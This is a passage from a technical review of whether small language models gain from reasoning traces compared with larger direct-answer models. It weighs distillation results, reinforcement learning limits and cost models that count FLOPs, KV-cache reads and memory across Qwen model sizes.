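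The main training set has 1.3 million general prompts. Twelve of the 18 benchmarks form four groups, by subject and answer format. The other six cover law, code and physics. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for the direct student and then for the reasoning student.

| Student | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice |
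|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24.9 → 41.3 | 49.6 → 43.5 | 17.7 → 22.4 | 28.6 → 29.9 |
| 1.5B | 37.0 → 60.5 | 65.2 → 65.0 | 24.1 → 43.7 | 41.2 → 56.1 |
| 3B | 52.2 → 64.7 | 72.0 → 75.6 | 39.9 → 55.4 | 60.3 → 70.9 |
| 7B | 56.4 → 70.4 | 79.1 → 84.2 | 45.0 → 66.3 | 63.9 → 85.7 |
| 14B | 66.1 → 74.2 | 82.3 → 90.4 | 53.6 → 74.7 | 76.2 → 90.9 |
| Teacher | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.1 | 94.6 |

On open-ended mathematics, the 3B reasoning student beats the 14B student that answers directly. But on general multiple-choice questions, reasoning lowers the 0.5B student's score by 6.1 points and makes no difference at 1.5B.

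Training on reasoning lowered scores more with a second training set, which had 300,000 mathematics prompts. On general open-ended questions, the 0.5B student scored 31.8 percent after learning direct answers to these prompts and 8.2 percent after learning the reasoning. At 14B the loss was 1.6 points. The subject of the prompts can't explain the loss, because the students that learned direct answers saw the same prompts as those that learned the reasoning.

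A "direct" answer from the student can include working as well as the result. In one training example, which asks for a limit, the direct answer is a worked solution of 1,417 characters, and the version with reasoning has 11,225. In mathematics, the experiment therefore compares short solutions with long ones that include checks and detours.

### The comparison at equal computation

The reasoning students write about 7 times as many tokens as the direct students on open-ended questions and 10 to 15 times as many on multiple-choice questions. Computation per token is roughly proportional to parameter count, so a 3B student that writes 7 times as many tokens uses about as much computation per answer as a 21B model that answers directly.

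Training costs more too, because the examples are longer. On open-ended mathematics, the 7B direct student roughly matches the 1.5B reasoning student, and the paper puts its training cost lower by a factor of 1.6. On general multiple-choice questions, it gives a factor of 5 between the 7B direct student and the 3B reasoning student. (These factors are rough. Together they imply that a 3B reasoning student costs three times as much to train as a 1.5B one, when it should cost a little over twice as much.)

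Boizard and colleagues conclude that no reasoning student matches a direct student with the same training compute at any size they tested. Taken literally, this conflicts with their later statement that reasoning models from 7B upward reliably capture the Pareto frontier for both training and inference.

Much of the conflict probably arises because the team trained no direct students larger than 14B. On open-ended mathematics, the 7B reasoning student scores 66.3 percent and the best direct student 53.6. No other option is more accurate and also uses less compute, so the reasoning student is on the frontier however much compute it uses. A direct model that used the same compute per answer would have about 49B parameters. The team's fitted curves are little help in estimating how such a model would score, because each fits four parameters to only five data points.

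Extrapolating the direct students' scores on open-ended mathematics gives a rough estimate of the missing comparison. With each doubling of model size, those scores rise by 6.2 points between 3B and 14B, and by 7.5 points over the whole range. The estimates below apply both rates to models larger than 14B and interpolate between the measured scores for smaller ones.

| Reasoning student | Its score | Direct model of equal cost per answer | Estimated score of the direct model |
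|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.4% | 3.5B | 41% |
| 1.5B | 43.7% | 10.5B | 50% |
| 3B | 55.4% | 21B | 57–58% |
| 7B | 66.3% | 49B | 65–67% |
| 14B | 74.7% | 98B | 71–75% |

On this estimate, small reasoning students do clearly worse than larger models that answer directly, and the two options are about equal when the student reaches 7B. This agrees with the paper's threshold but doesn't support the stronger claim that reasoning dominates from that size up. On general open-ended questions, the same method favours the direct model even against a 7B reasoning student, with a score of at least 77 percent against 70.4. The linear extrapolation probably overestimates the large direct models' scores, because gains shrink as scores approach the maximum. Training Qwen2.5-32B or 72B on the direct answers would be a better test.

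The result also depends on how long the teacher's answers are. Zeng and colleagues' method shortened the answers of small Qwen3 models to about a third of their length with little loss of accuracy. If it did the same for the 3B reasoning student, each answer would take about as much compute as one from the 7B direct student, which scores 10 points lower than the 3B student on open-ended mathematics. The finding that reasoning is inefficient below 7B may therefore be partly due to Qwen3's unnecessarily long traces.

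### What the answer format explains

Boizard and colleagues argue that whether reasoning is worth the extra compute depends more on the answer format than on the subject. To separate the two, they compared one open-ended and one multiple-choice benchmark in each of law, code and physics. On open-ended code questions, a 7B reasoning student matched a direct model at the same inference compute. On multiple-choice code questions, a 3B reasoning student needed 10 times the inference compute of a 7B direct student with similar accuracy.

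The pairs differ in more than format, though. In the open-ended code benchmark, models summarize C programs, while the multiple-choice one has computer science exam questions. Removing the answer options from a single set of questions would be a cleaner test.

The format effect is also partly arithmetic, because the same amount of reasoning multiplies the token count far more when the direct answer is a single letter than when it is a paragraph.

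### Tokens spent on wrong answers

Small reasoning students waste many tokens on questions they get wrong. Wrong traces are about twice as long as correct ones at 0.5B and 1.5 times as long at 14B. Boizard and colleagues read some of the wrong traces and found that the smaller models often followed dead ends or restated the problem without making progress.

Accuracy makes the difference much larger. On open-ended mathematics, the 0.5B student answers 22.4 percent of questions correctly. If its wrong traces are twice as long as its correct ones, 87 percent of its tokens go into wrong answers, and it writes the equivalent of 7.9 correct traces for each correct answer. The 14B student answers 74.7 percent correctly. If its wrong traces are 1.5 times as long as its correct ones, 34 percent of its tokens go into wrong answers, and it writes the equivalent of 1.5 correct traces for each correct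 answer.

The team tried to reduce this waste by stopping long traces early. They tested five length limits, set at percentiles of each model's answer lengths, and with every limit accuracy fell enough to cancel the savings. Stopping a trace that was heading for a wrong answer saves tokens without changing accuracy, but the limits also stopped traces that were heading for correct answers, because hard questions need long traces even when the model solves them. On some mathematics tests, the students did better when the team raised the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

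### Mixing direct and reasoning examples

In sequential training, Boizard and colleagues gave the students direct examples first and reasoning examples afterwards. With only 25 percent reasoning examples, the students kept most of the gain from training on reasoning alone, except for the 0.5B and 1.5B students on general multiple-choice questions. If a reasoning example is 10 times as long as a direct one, this mixture uses about a third as many training tokens as reasoning alone.

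When the two kinds of example were shuffled together, with 25 to 50 percent reasoning examples, the students improved on mathematics but kept their answers short. Above 50 percent, they switched to long reasoning almost everywhere and lost the saving in tokens. Shuffling therefore suits a developer who wants to use fewer tokens per answer, while the sequential order suits one who wants to use less compute for training. These results are averages over the student sizes, so they do not show whether the smallest students benefit as much as the others.

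The team repeated parts of the experiment with a different teacher, Nemotron-Super-49B, and with Gemma 3 students of 1B, 4B and 12B parameters, and reported the same main patterns.

### Can small students learn from long reasoning?

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, that small students learn less from long reasoning traces than from short solutions. They trained ten Qwen and Llama students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, using one teacher that wrote long traces and another that wrote short solutions. All five students up to 3B did better with the short solutions, and all five from 7B up did better with the long traces. The difference ranged from 7 points in favour of short solutions at 1.5B to almost 14 points in favour of long traces at 32B. A 3B student did best on a mixture with 20 percent long traces,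 scoring 45.9 percent, against 43.4 with short solutions alone and 40.3 with long traces alone.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that these comparisons lack a baseline. They reran the experiment with the original code and data and also tested the students before distillation. Most students were better at mathematics before distillation than after it, so the result at small sizes may mean only that short solutions do less harm.

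Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose other reasoning tasks, on which the students had more to learn, and kept those where distillation helped. The smallest students learned better from the short-solution teacher in only two of ten such tasks, and this advantage faded with larger students. A similar advantage for a smaller teacher over a larger one appeared in eight of eleven tasks. When the stronger teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the weaker teacher's students.

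The amount of training data also matters. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 of DeepSeek-R1's long solutions. With 8,000 solutions, even a 14B model fell from 50 to 45 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. With 16,000, it scored well above its original 50 percent, and with 32,000, the 1.5B Qwen model slightly exceeded its original score. Two of the smallest models never regained their original scores. After training on all 220,000 solutions, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11 percent, down from 14, and Gemma 3 1B scored 15 percent, down from 24.

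The results of *Scale or Reason?* fit this pattern fairly well. In that paper, reasoning lowered the 0.5B student's score on open-ended mathematics by 5.3 points with 300,000 mathematics examples and raised it by 4.7 points with 1.3 million general examples. But the second set was also more varied, so quantity may not fully explain the difference.

Luo and colleagues attribute the damage to accumulated errors. After training on 8,000 examples, the share of answers in which Qwen models reconsidered their work rose from under 5 percent to about 75 percent, and these answers were much longer. The models had learned to write "wait" before they had learned to check their work properly. If each step has a 2 percent chance of an uncorrected error, a 15-step solution is right 74 percent of the time and a 60-step solution 30 percent of the time.

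The training settings may have made the damage worse. The team used batches of 8 examples for the smallest data set and 128 for the two largest. They kept the learning rate the same throughout, at 10 times the rate Boizard and colleagues selected through a search for a 7B reasoning student. Small batches at a high learning rate make training noisy, which could explain part of the drop at 8,000 examples but is less likely to explain the 0.5B and 1B models' failure at 220,000.

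### Learning to reason but not to stop

A student model that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from the kinds of mistakes it makes, as *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, should help.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and three smaller Qwen3 models as students, on three mathematics benchmarks.

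| Student | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 54.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.7B | 44.0% | 39.2% |
| 0.6B | 32.8% | 29.4% |

The two smaller students did worse with reasoning, although their teacher scored 85.7 percent with reasoning and 59.5 percent without. When these students reasoned, a larger share of their answers were correct, but they gave fewer answers because they often reached the token limit while still reasoning. Many of their unfinished responses contained the correct value.

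The students lost the ability to stop because of how the teacher scores text. The teacher's scores mostly support stopping where a student ends its reasoning. But in a typical response that runs to the length limit, the teacher never gives the end marker a probability above about one in ten million, so nothing pushes the student to stop. Training can only keep or remove the stops that a student already makes. Before training, 52 percent of the 4B student's stops came with a correct answer, compared with 13 percent at 1.7B and 4 percent at 0.6B, so the smaller students had few stops worth keeping.

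The table is an imperfect comparison because the reasoning students first trained on 5,878 short solutions, while the direct students started from the pretrained models. Still, the 1.5B student in *Scale or Reason?*, which learned by copying complete traces that each ended in a sensible place, gained 19.6 points from reasoning on open-ended mathematics. This contrast suggests that the training method matters a great deal at this size.

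### Do small or large models gain more?

Bi and colleagues found that reasoning improved small models by 15 to 20 percent and large ones by 5 to 10 percent in medical tests. In *Scale or Reason?*, whether small or large models gain more depends on the kind of question. On general open-ended questions, the gain falls from 16.4 points at 0.5B to 8.1 at 14B, while on general multiple-choice questions it rises from −6.1 to +8.1.

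Weak models have more room to improve, so comparing point gains favors them. A fairer measure is the share of the gap between the direct student and the teacher that reasoning closes. The shares below are calculated from the scores above.

| Student | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Mathematics, open-ended | Mathematics, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 28% | −13% | 6% | 2% |
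| 1.5B | 50% | −1% | 29% | 28% |
| 3B | 39% | 15% | 30% | 31% |
| 7B | 50% | 31% | 45% | 71% |
| 14B | 44% | 62% | 55% | 80% |

By this measure, larger students gain more in three of the four groups, and the fourth shows no clear trend from 1.5B up. Small models seemed to benefit more on general open-ended questions mostly because they had more room to improve.

*Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tested whether models call the right software tool. Reasoning raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 22.9 to 57.7 percent and Qwen3-4B's from 74.6 to 86.7 percent. The smaller model gained almost three times as many percentage points, but with the same adjustment the gains are similar, since reasoning removed 45 percent of the smaller model's errors and 48 percent of the larger model's.

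Room to improve probably explains only part of the medical results. On the harder heart-disease questions, the 1.7B model scored 45 percent with unlimited reasoning and the 235B model scored 62.5 percent. If the typical gains apply to these questions, reasoning removed between 21 and 27 percent of the small model's errors and between 12 and 21 percent of the large model's.

The two studies also use different baselines. Bi and colleagues removed the reasoning from reasoning models, whereas the direct students in *Scale or Reason?* were trained to answer without it. A model trained to reason may do worse without reasoning than a model trained to answer directly. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) says that Qwen3 is not well tuned for reasoning tasks in direct mode, so switching its reasoning on and off can overstate what reasoning adds. If small models depend more on reasoning, this would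 also exaggerate their advantage.

Larger models therefore seem to benefit more from reasoning, at least when they learned by copying a teacher. The comparison with trained direct students is more relevant to a developer choosing what to train. Someone deciding whether to switch on reasoning in a small hybrid model they have already downloaded can expect a large gain in points, provided the model finishes its answer.

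### Reinforcement learning instead of distillation

Boizard and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning because, they say, it usually works less well than distillation at these sizes. They cite DeepSeek's comparison, in which a distilled model averaged 71.6 percent and a model trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.5 percent. Mistral found a much smaller difference for a 24B model, 60.7 percent against 58.9 percent.

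*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) reports average scores on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5 7B and 14B before and after reinforcement learning. The 7B model rose from 37.9 to 51.0 percent and the 14B model from 37.7 to 54.6 percent. Because the two started almost level, the larger model's bigger gain can't be explained by more room to improve. With 64 attempts per question, training hardly changed the share of questions solved at least once, which rose from 75.4 to 76.0 percent at 7B and did not change at 14B. Training had made the models more reliable on questions they could already solve sometimes.

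*Solving Without Stopping* found a similar limit for on-policy distillation. In all 27 combinations of training route, student size and benchmark, the trained student's single-attempt accuracy stayed below the share of questions it had solved at least once in many attempts before training. This helps explain why the smallest models gain so little despite having the most room to improve. They rarely produce a correct solution that training could reinforce. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model with 135 million parameters that solved 24 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. After training, it solved 21, or 16 with a longer limit. The paper suggests that correct answers were too rare to learn from, but does not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

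Training settings can also produce an apparent effect of size. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), four models from 2.3B to 31B learned to act as sellers. When all four used the same learning rate, larger models gained more. With a rate three times as high, the 4.5B model improved the most over its original version.

Distillation followed by reinforcement learning also works well. Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone barely improved models with 0.5B to 3B parameters, but improved them quickly after they had been trained on 128,000 long solutions. Even the 0.5B model, which that training had made worse, ended 13 percent above its original score after reinforcement learning.

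A small model trained on a task can beat a much larger one that was not. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen3-4B's score on a set of algorithmic problems from 17.5 to 63.3 percent, while Qwen3-32B scored 29.3 percent without this training. All models had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off the larger model's reasoning.

But when training data for the exact task is available, a small model may not need to reason. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) tested models from 0.6B to 4B on choosing what a name refers to, such as whether "Mercury" means the planet, the element or the singer. Some models were trained to score or pick candidates directly, and others to reason, using distillation or reinforcement learning. The reasoning models' results also came from a vote over ten answers, which took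 far more compute. On text like their training data, reasoning models did better only at 0.6B, and the best 4B model answered directly. On subjects and entities absent from training, reasoning was decisively better.

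## Converting tokens into compute and memory cost

Generating a token takes more resources with some models than with others, and more late in a long answer than at the start. The comparisons between small reasoning students and larger direct ones assumed that computation per token is proportional to parameter count. This assumption counts only arithmetic, but on long answers, chips can spend far more time fetching stored data than calculating. Including that time can change which model size is the best choice.

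### Two operations per active parameter

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A model with $N_a$ active parameters therefore needs about $2N_a$ FLOPs per token, and an answer of $L$ tokens needs

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2\,N_a\,L.$$

The table applies this rule to the average answer lengths that Du and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5 on OckBench.

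| Qwen3.5 model | Tokens per question | FLOPs per question | FLOPs per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 116,222 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 35B-A3B | 43,364 | 0.26 × 10¹⁵ | 0.57 × 10¹⁵ |
| 122B-A10B | 23,554 | 0.47 × 10¹⁵ | 0.88 × 10¹⁵ |
| 397B-A17B | 26,178 | 0.89 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The 9B model uses more than twice as much computation per question as the 397B model. It uses about half as much per token, but its answers are 4.4 times as long. It would use less computation than the 397B model if its answers averaged fewer than about 49,000 tokens, so repetition, which probably lengthened them, could account for the whole disadvantage. The 35B-A3B model is more accurate than the 9B model and uses an eighth of the computation.

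### Attention and the length of the answer

The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each new token to the earlier ones. For each token, every attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector in the KV cache. To generate a token, the layer computes several query vectors, compares them with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving the best matches the most weight. The 10,000th token therefore takes about ten times as much attention work as the 1,000th. Over an answer of $L$ tokens, the total attention work is proportional to $1 + 2 + \dots + L$, or about $L^2/2$.

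With this term included, the total is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 2N_aL + 4\,a\,h\,d_h\left(L_0L + \frac{L^2}{2}\right),$$

where $a$ is the number of attention layers, $h$ the number of query vectors (or heads) per layer, $d_h$ the length of each vector, and $L_0$ the length of the prompt. According to Qwen, the 9B model has 8 such layers with 16 heads of dimension 256. The 397B model has 15, with 32 heads of the same dimension. With a short prompt, attention adds 0.89 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to the smaller model's average answer and 0.17 × 10¹⁵ to the larger one's. The 9B model then needs 2.8 times as much computation as the 397B model.

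Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) derive a more detailed formula of this kind in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*. They estimate that attention makes up about 12 percent of the arithmetic at 4,000 tokens, 35 percent at 16,000 and more than half at 32,000. These figures are for models with full attention in every layer. They seem to describe the arithmetic for a single token with that many tokens before it, so the share over a whole answer of that length would be lower.

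Because of the squared term, using the average length underestimates compute when lengths vary. If half of a model's answers have 5,000 tokens and half have 45,000, the average is 25,000, but the attention compute is 1.64 times what it would be if every answer had 25,000 tokens.

### The Kinetics cost model

Models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which keep the weights and the KV cache in memory and have to read them for every new token. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this reading in the cost. Providers generate many answers at once in a batch. One reading of the weights serves the whole batch, but each answer has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache reading per answer. *Kinetics* assumes a batch so large that the weight reading is negligible next to the cache reading.

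For a single answer, their model is

$$C = 2N_aL + rD\,(2L_0L + L^2) + I\,D\,(2L_0L + L^2).$$

Here $D$ is the number of values that the cache stores per token, $r$ is the number of query heads that share each stored key, and $I$ is the number of FLOPs a GPU can perform in the time it takes to read one byte. Multiplying by $I$ converts memory reads into equivalent FLOPs (eFLOPs).

- $2N_aL$ is the simple rule.
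- The term with $rD$ is the arithmetic of attention. Its first part covers the prompt and its second part the answer so far.
- The term with $ID$ is the reading of the cache, split in the same way. Each value takes two bytes, which cancels the factor of one half from the sum over the answer.

Doubling an answer's length doubles both the number of tokens and the average amount of cache read per token, so the last term quadruples. Since $I$ is much larger than $r$ on current hardware, this term is larger than the others for long answers. Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that attention, including cache reads, uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the parameter arithmetic once an answer exceeds 4,096 tokens.

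Small models have large caches relative to their weights. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 GB of cache, almost three times the 1.2 GB that its weights occupy. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache. Across the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters increases the cache by only 18%.

If $I$ is 300, for example, a 32,000-token answer costs only 2.4 times as much from the 32B model as from the 0.6B model. Because of the quadratic growth, the 0.6B model can write only about 1.5 times as many tokens as the 32B model at the same cost, compared with 53 times as many under the simple rule.

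Sadhukhan and colleagues give a similar example with models closer in size. By the simple rule, the budget for 8,000 tokens from a 14B model covers about 24,000 from a 4B model (28,000 to be exact), enough for the small model to finish most tasks. When the cache dominates resource use, the same budget covers only about 9,000 tokens from the 4B model.

The prompt terms can become important in agents, which work through many steps. Wani and colleagues point out that text an agent keeps from one step becomes part of the prompt for the next. If an agent keeps 5,000 tokens from each step, the tenth step starts with 45,000 tokens in addition to the original prompt, and the model has to attend to all of them each time it generates a new token.

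### Where it pays to enlarge the model first

Sadhukhan and colleagues used this cost model to compare the Qwen3 sizes from 0.6B to 32B on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 50 programming problems. They varied the maximum answer length up to 32,000 tokens and found the most accurate combination of size and length for each budget. Extra budget usually improved accuracy more when spent on a larger model until the size reached 14B, after which longer reasoning helped more. Only the 14B and 32B models benefited much from answers longer than 10,000 tokens, and the 0.6B model was the best choice only at budgets where accuracy was negligible. Choosing sizes this way, rather than by FLOPs alone, reduced the cost of reaching a given accuracy by up to a factor of three.

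The same threshold appeared when the models made several attempts at each problem and only the best one counted. The 14B model's advantage is less clear at low accuracy. Sadhukhan and colleagues write that it beats the 4B and 8B models even below 40 percent accuracy, but they write in their appendix that the 4B and 14B models alternate as leader below that point.

In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, the threshold was 7B. Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute this to the size of the key-value cache. For 32,000 tokens, the 7B model's cache takes 1.75 GB and the 14B model's takes 6 GB, which is 3.4 times as much memory for twice the parameters.

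Cache sizes may explain the Qwen3 threshold as well. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) lists the cache for 30,000 tokens as 4.12 GB for both the 4B and 8B models, 4.58 GB for 14B and 7.32 GB for 32B. If reading the cache is nearly the whole cost, going from 4B to 8B adds almost nothing, going from 8B to 14B adds 11 percent, and going from 14B to 32B adds 60 percent. In both families, the threshold lies just before the largest jump in cache size. The 32B model also scores only about 3 points higher than the 14B model on AIME 2024, so there is little reason to switch to it early. The 14B threshold therefore depends on how Alibaba designed and trained Qwen3, and another family could have its threshold at a different size.

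The result also depends on the batch size, which is the number of answers the GPU generates at once. The table shows the estimated amount of memory a GPU reads per token, averaged over a 30,000-token answer. The estimates use the sizes from Kim and colleagues, with weights stored in 8 bits. The middle column assumes an 80 GB GPU that generates as many answers at once as fit in its memory.

| Qwen3 model | One answer at a time | Full 80 GB GPU (answers at once) | Very large batch |
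|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.3 GB | 1.6 GB (24) | 1.6 GB |
| 4B | 6.3 GB | 2.3 GB (18) | 2.1 GB |
| 14B | 17.8 GB | 3.4 GB (14) | 2.3 GB |
| 32B | 36.3 GB | 9.1 GB (6) | 3.7 GB |

The 32B model reads 2.3 times as much data from memory as the 0.6B model in a very large batch, but 5.6 times as much on a single GPU filled to capacity and 16 times as much when serving one user. On a small server, long caches leave room for only a few answers at once beside the weights, so batches never get as large as Sadhukhan and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that their analysis applies to large cloud systems and that smaller models may suit local use better.

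### The frontier in FLOPs

Prucs and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about small models. They tested 19 open models and settings, from 1B to 30B parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025, HMMT and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once, with its full context window available. Small models with long reasoning were on the Pareto frontier of accuracy against FLOPs, and often matched much larger models with fewer FLOPs. MoE models were on the frontier most consistently.

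The different measures of cost explain much of the disagreement with *Kinetics*. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only FLOPs, models of every size occupied a meaningful part of their frontier too. When they also counted memory reads for the same answers, the small models dropped off it.

The choice of models also affects the comparison. In the tests by Prucs and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 76.7 percent on AIME 2025, while Gemma 3 27B, the largest dense model, scored 26.7 percent. But Gemma 3 isn't a reasoning model, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of size. Sadhukhan and colleagues compared sizes within one family, where the small models don't have the advantage of reasoning training over the large ones.

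The evidence for MoE models is stronger, because the tests include two Qwen3 reasoning models from the same update. Despite having slightly fewer active parameters, the 30B-A3B model beat the 4B model on all five benchmarks, including by 16.6 points on HMMT and 8.6 on GPQA Diamond. Its advantage in FLOPs may be larger than reported. Prucs and colleagues list its experts as 6,144 units wide, which would give the model more than 230B parameters instead of 30B. If they used that width in their formula, they overestimated its FLOPs about fivefold. However, FLOPs do not measure the memory that all its experts occupy.

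Some of the accuracy figures are also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025, compared with an official 76.3, and 23.3 percent on HMMT, compared with 61.5. With one attempt at each of 30 questions, chance can explain a difference of several points, but probably not 38. To prevent loops, Prucs and colleagues applied a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score by 0.05 each time the token has appeared. Common words and symbols appear hundreds of times in a long chain of reasoning, so the penalty can become severe. It may have lowered some models' accuracy, although Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost less than 5 points on AIME under the same setting.

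To compare models released at different times, Prucs and colleagues combine accuracy and computation in an efficiency score,

$$S = \frac{\text{average accuracy}}{\log_{10}(\text{average FLOPs})}.$$

This score can rank models differently depending on the unit of computation. Suppose model A reaches 60 percent accuracy with 10¹⁴ FLOPs per question and model B reaches 70 percent with 10¹⁶. In FLOPs, B scores slightly higher, with 70/16 = 4.4 against A's 60/14 = 4.3. In teraFLOPs (units of 10¹² FLOPs), A scores much higher, with 60/2 = 30 against B's 70/4 = 17.5. The ranking changes because switching units subtracts 12 from both logarithms, which shrinks A's denominator by a larger proportion than B's.

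With FLOPs as the unit, the score also depends mostly on accuracy. At the same accuracy, a thousandfold increase in compute, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs, lowers the score by only 19 percent. The rise in the score between 2023 and 2025 therefore comes mostly from higher accuracy.

Du and colleagues' own score is accuracy minus $10\ln(T/10{,}000 + 1)$, where $T$ is the average number of tokens. It avoids the problem with units because it divides $T$ by a fixed number of tokens. However, the weight of 10 is still a judgement call, and the score counts a token from a 9B model the same as one from a 397B model. Comparing how much computation each model needs to reach a given accuracy would avoid both problems.

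### When memory is the limit

People who run a model on their own computer are often limited instead by whether the weights and the cache fit in memory. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so lengthy reasoning matters less for this limit than it does for cost in the *Kinetics* model.

Kim and colleagues tested more than 1,700 combinations of settings for the six dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B. They stored each weight in 16, 8 or 4 bits (a technique called quantization) and made the models reason for between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens. If a model was about to stop early, the software inserted the word "Wait" to make it continue.

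The best use of extra memory changed at the size of a 4B model with 8-bit weights, which takes up 4.2 GB. Below this size, extra memory helped more when used for weights than for longer reasoning. For example, the 1.7B model with 6,000 tokens beat the 0.6B model with 18,000, when both had 8-bit weights and each used about 2.6 GB in total. The larger model was also faster, because the time to answer depended mostly on the number of tokens. For models of 4.2 GB and above, extra memory was better used for longer reasoning, until accuracy stopped improving. Taking a majority vote over several answers was also worth the memory only at these sizes.

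On AIME 2025, a smaller model at higher precision was often a better use of memory than a larger one at lower precision. The 8B model in 8 bits consistently beat the 14B model in 4 bits, with both taking up about 9 GB. On GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge, 4-bit weights were usually best. They fit more parameters into the same memory, so this result fits the evidence that storing facts requires parameters.

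Sharing the weights among several answers changed the result in the same direction as in *Kinetics*. With 16 answers in progress, the 0.6B model was never on the frontier.

### What newer attention designs change

Qwen3 and the distilled R1 models read their entire cache for every token they generate. Several newer methods reduce the amount read, and which model sizes benefit most depends on the method.

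In sparse attention, each new token reads only a limited number $B$ of the cached tokens, so the total number of tokens read grows with $L \times B$ instead of $L^2$. The following estimates for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B again use $I = 300$. The first row is for a 32,000-token answer from Qwen3-32B.

| Cached tokens read per new token | Cost per token, 32B relative to 0.6B | Extra length the 0.6B model can afford |
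|---|---|---|
| All | 2.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4,096 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,024 | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 128 | 13 times | 13 times |

Small models regain much of their advantage, but only if generating each token requires reading very little from memory. In experiments by Sadhukhan and colleagues, sparse attention returned the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B models to a wider part of the frontier, so the 14B threshold no longer applied in the same way.

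Their most favourable results assume that finding the most relevant cached tokens uses no resources. A practical version groups the cache into blocks, compares each query with the average key of each block, and reads only the best matches. This version reached the same accuracy as full attention with up to 8.6 times fewer resources. On a server with eight H200 GPUs, it increased the estimated throughput of the 0.6B model about 26-fold. This estimate comes from measurements of single layers, so a complete system might gain less.

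*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, in which the model keeps the prompt and the most recent few thousand tokens and discards everything in between. The discarded tokens may no longer be needed, as when a long calculation uses a subtotal but not the steps that produced it. With a 4,096-token window and no retraining, Qwen3-1.7B was as accurate as with full attention and ran about three times as fast. Over a 30,000-token generation, this model's full cache averages 1.6 GB and the shortened one about 0.45 GB, so a speedup of this size is plausible.

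Keeping the prompt was essential. With only the recent tokens, the model no longer had access to the problem it was solving, and accuracy soon stopped rising. This may partly explain why Sadhukhan and colleagues got poor results from a similar method, which they call local attention. They also let it read at most 1,024 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues mainly tested the 1.7B model, so their results do not show how the method would change the choice between model sizes.

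Kim and colleagues compared discarding parts of the cache with storing all of it at lower precision. Both methods improved accuracy for a given amount of memory. Discarding worked better for small models, which lost accuracy when the cache was stored in 4 bits. For larger models, the two methods worked about equally well.

Other designs build the saving into the model. In Qwen3.5, three out of four layers use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache. The dense 27B model has full attention in 16 of its 64 layers, and Qwen3-Next used the same ratio. OpenAI's gpt-oss models alternate between full attention and a sliding window. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, an overview of recent designs, notes that every major Chinese developer now has its own approach to attention. Cost formulas therefore have to account for each model's attention design. A Hugging Face user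 found that a memory-estimation tool overestimated the cache size of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by a factor of two because it assumed full attention in all 60 layers and the wrong head size.

Based on its published dimensions, Qwen3.5-9B stores about 33 kB of cache per token at 16-bit precision, or roughly 1 GB for 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.5 GB for Qwen3-8B. A larger Qwen3.5 model does not necessarily need a larger cache. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stores 31 kB per token, slightly less than the 9B model, because each of its full-attention layers has half as many key-value heads.

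In the *Kinetics* cost model with $I = 300$, a 26,000-token answer would then cost only about 10 to 35 percent more from the 397B model than from the 9B model, depending on how much reading and writing the fixed-size summaries require. At the answer lengths on OckBench, the 9B model would cost more than ten times as much as the 397B model, compared with 2.3 times under the simple rule.

Only a very large system would come close to these figures. Generating 1,000 answers at once would take about 1.2 TB of GPU memory with 8-bit weights, and reading the 397B model's weights would still take about as long as reading the caches. Even then, the smaller model would be several times as expensive to run as the larger one at the OckBench lengths.

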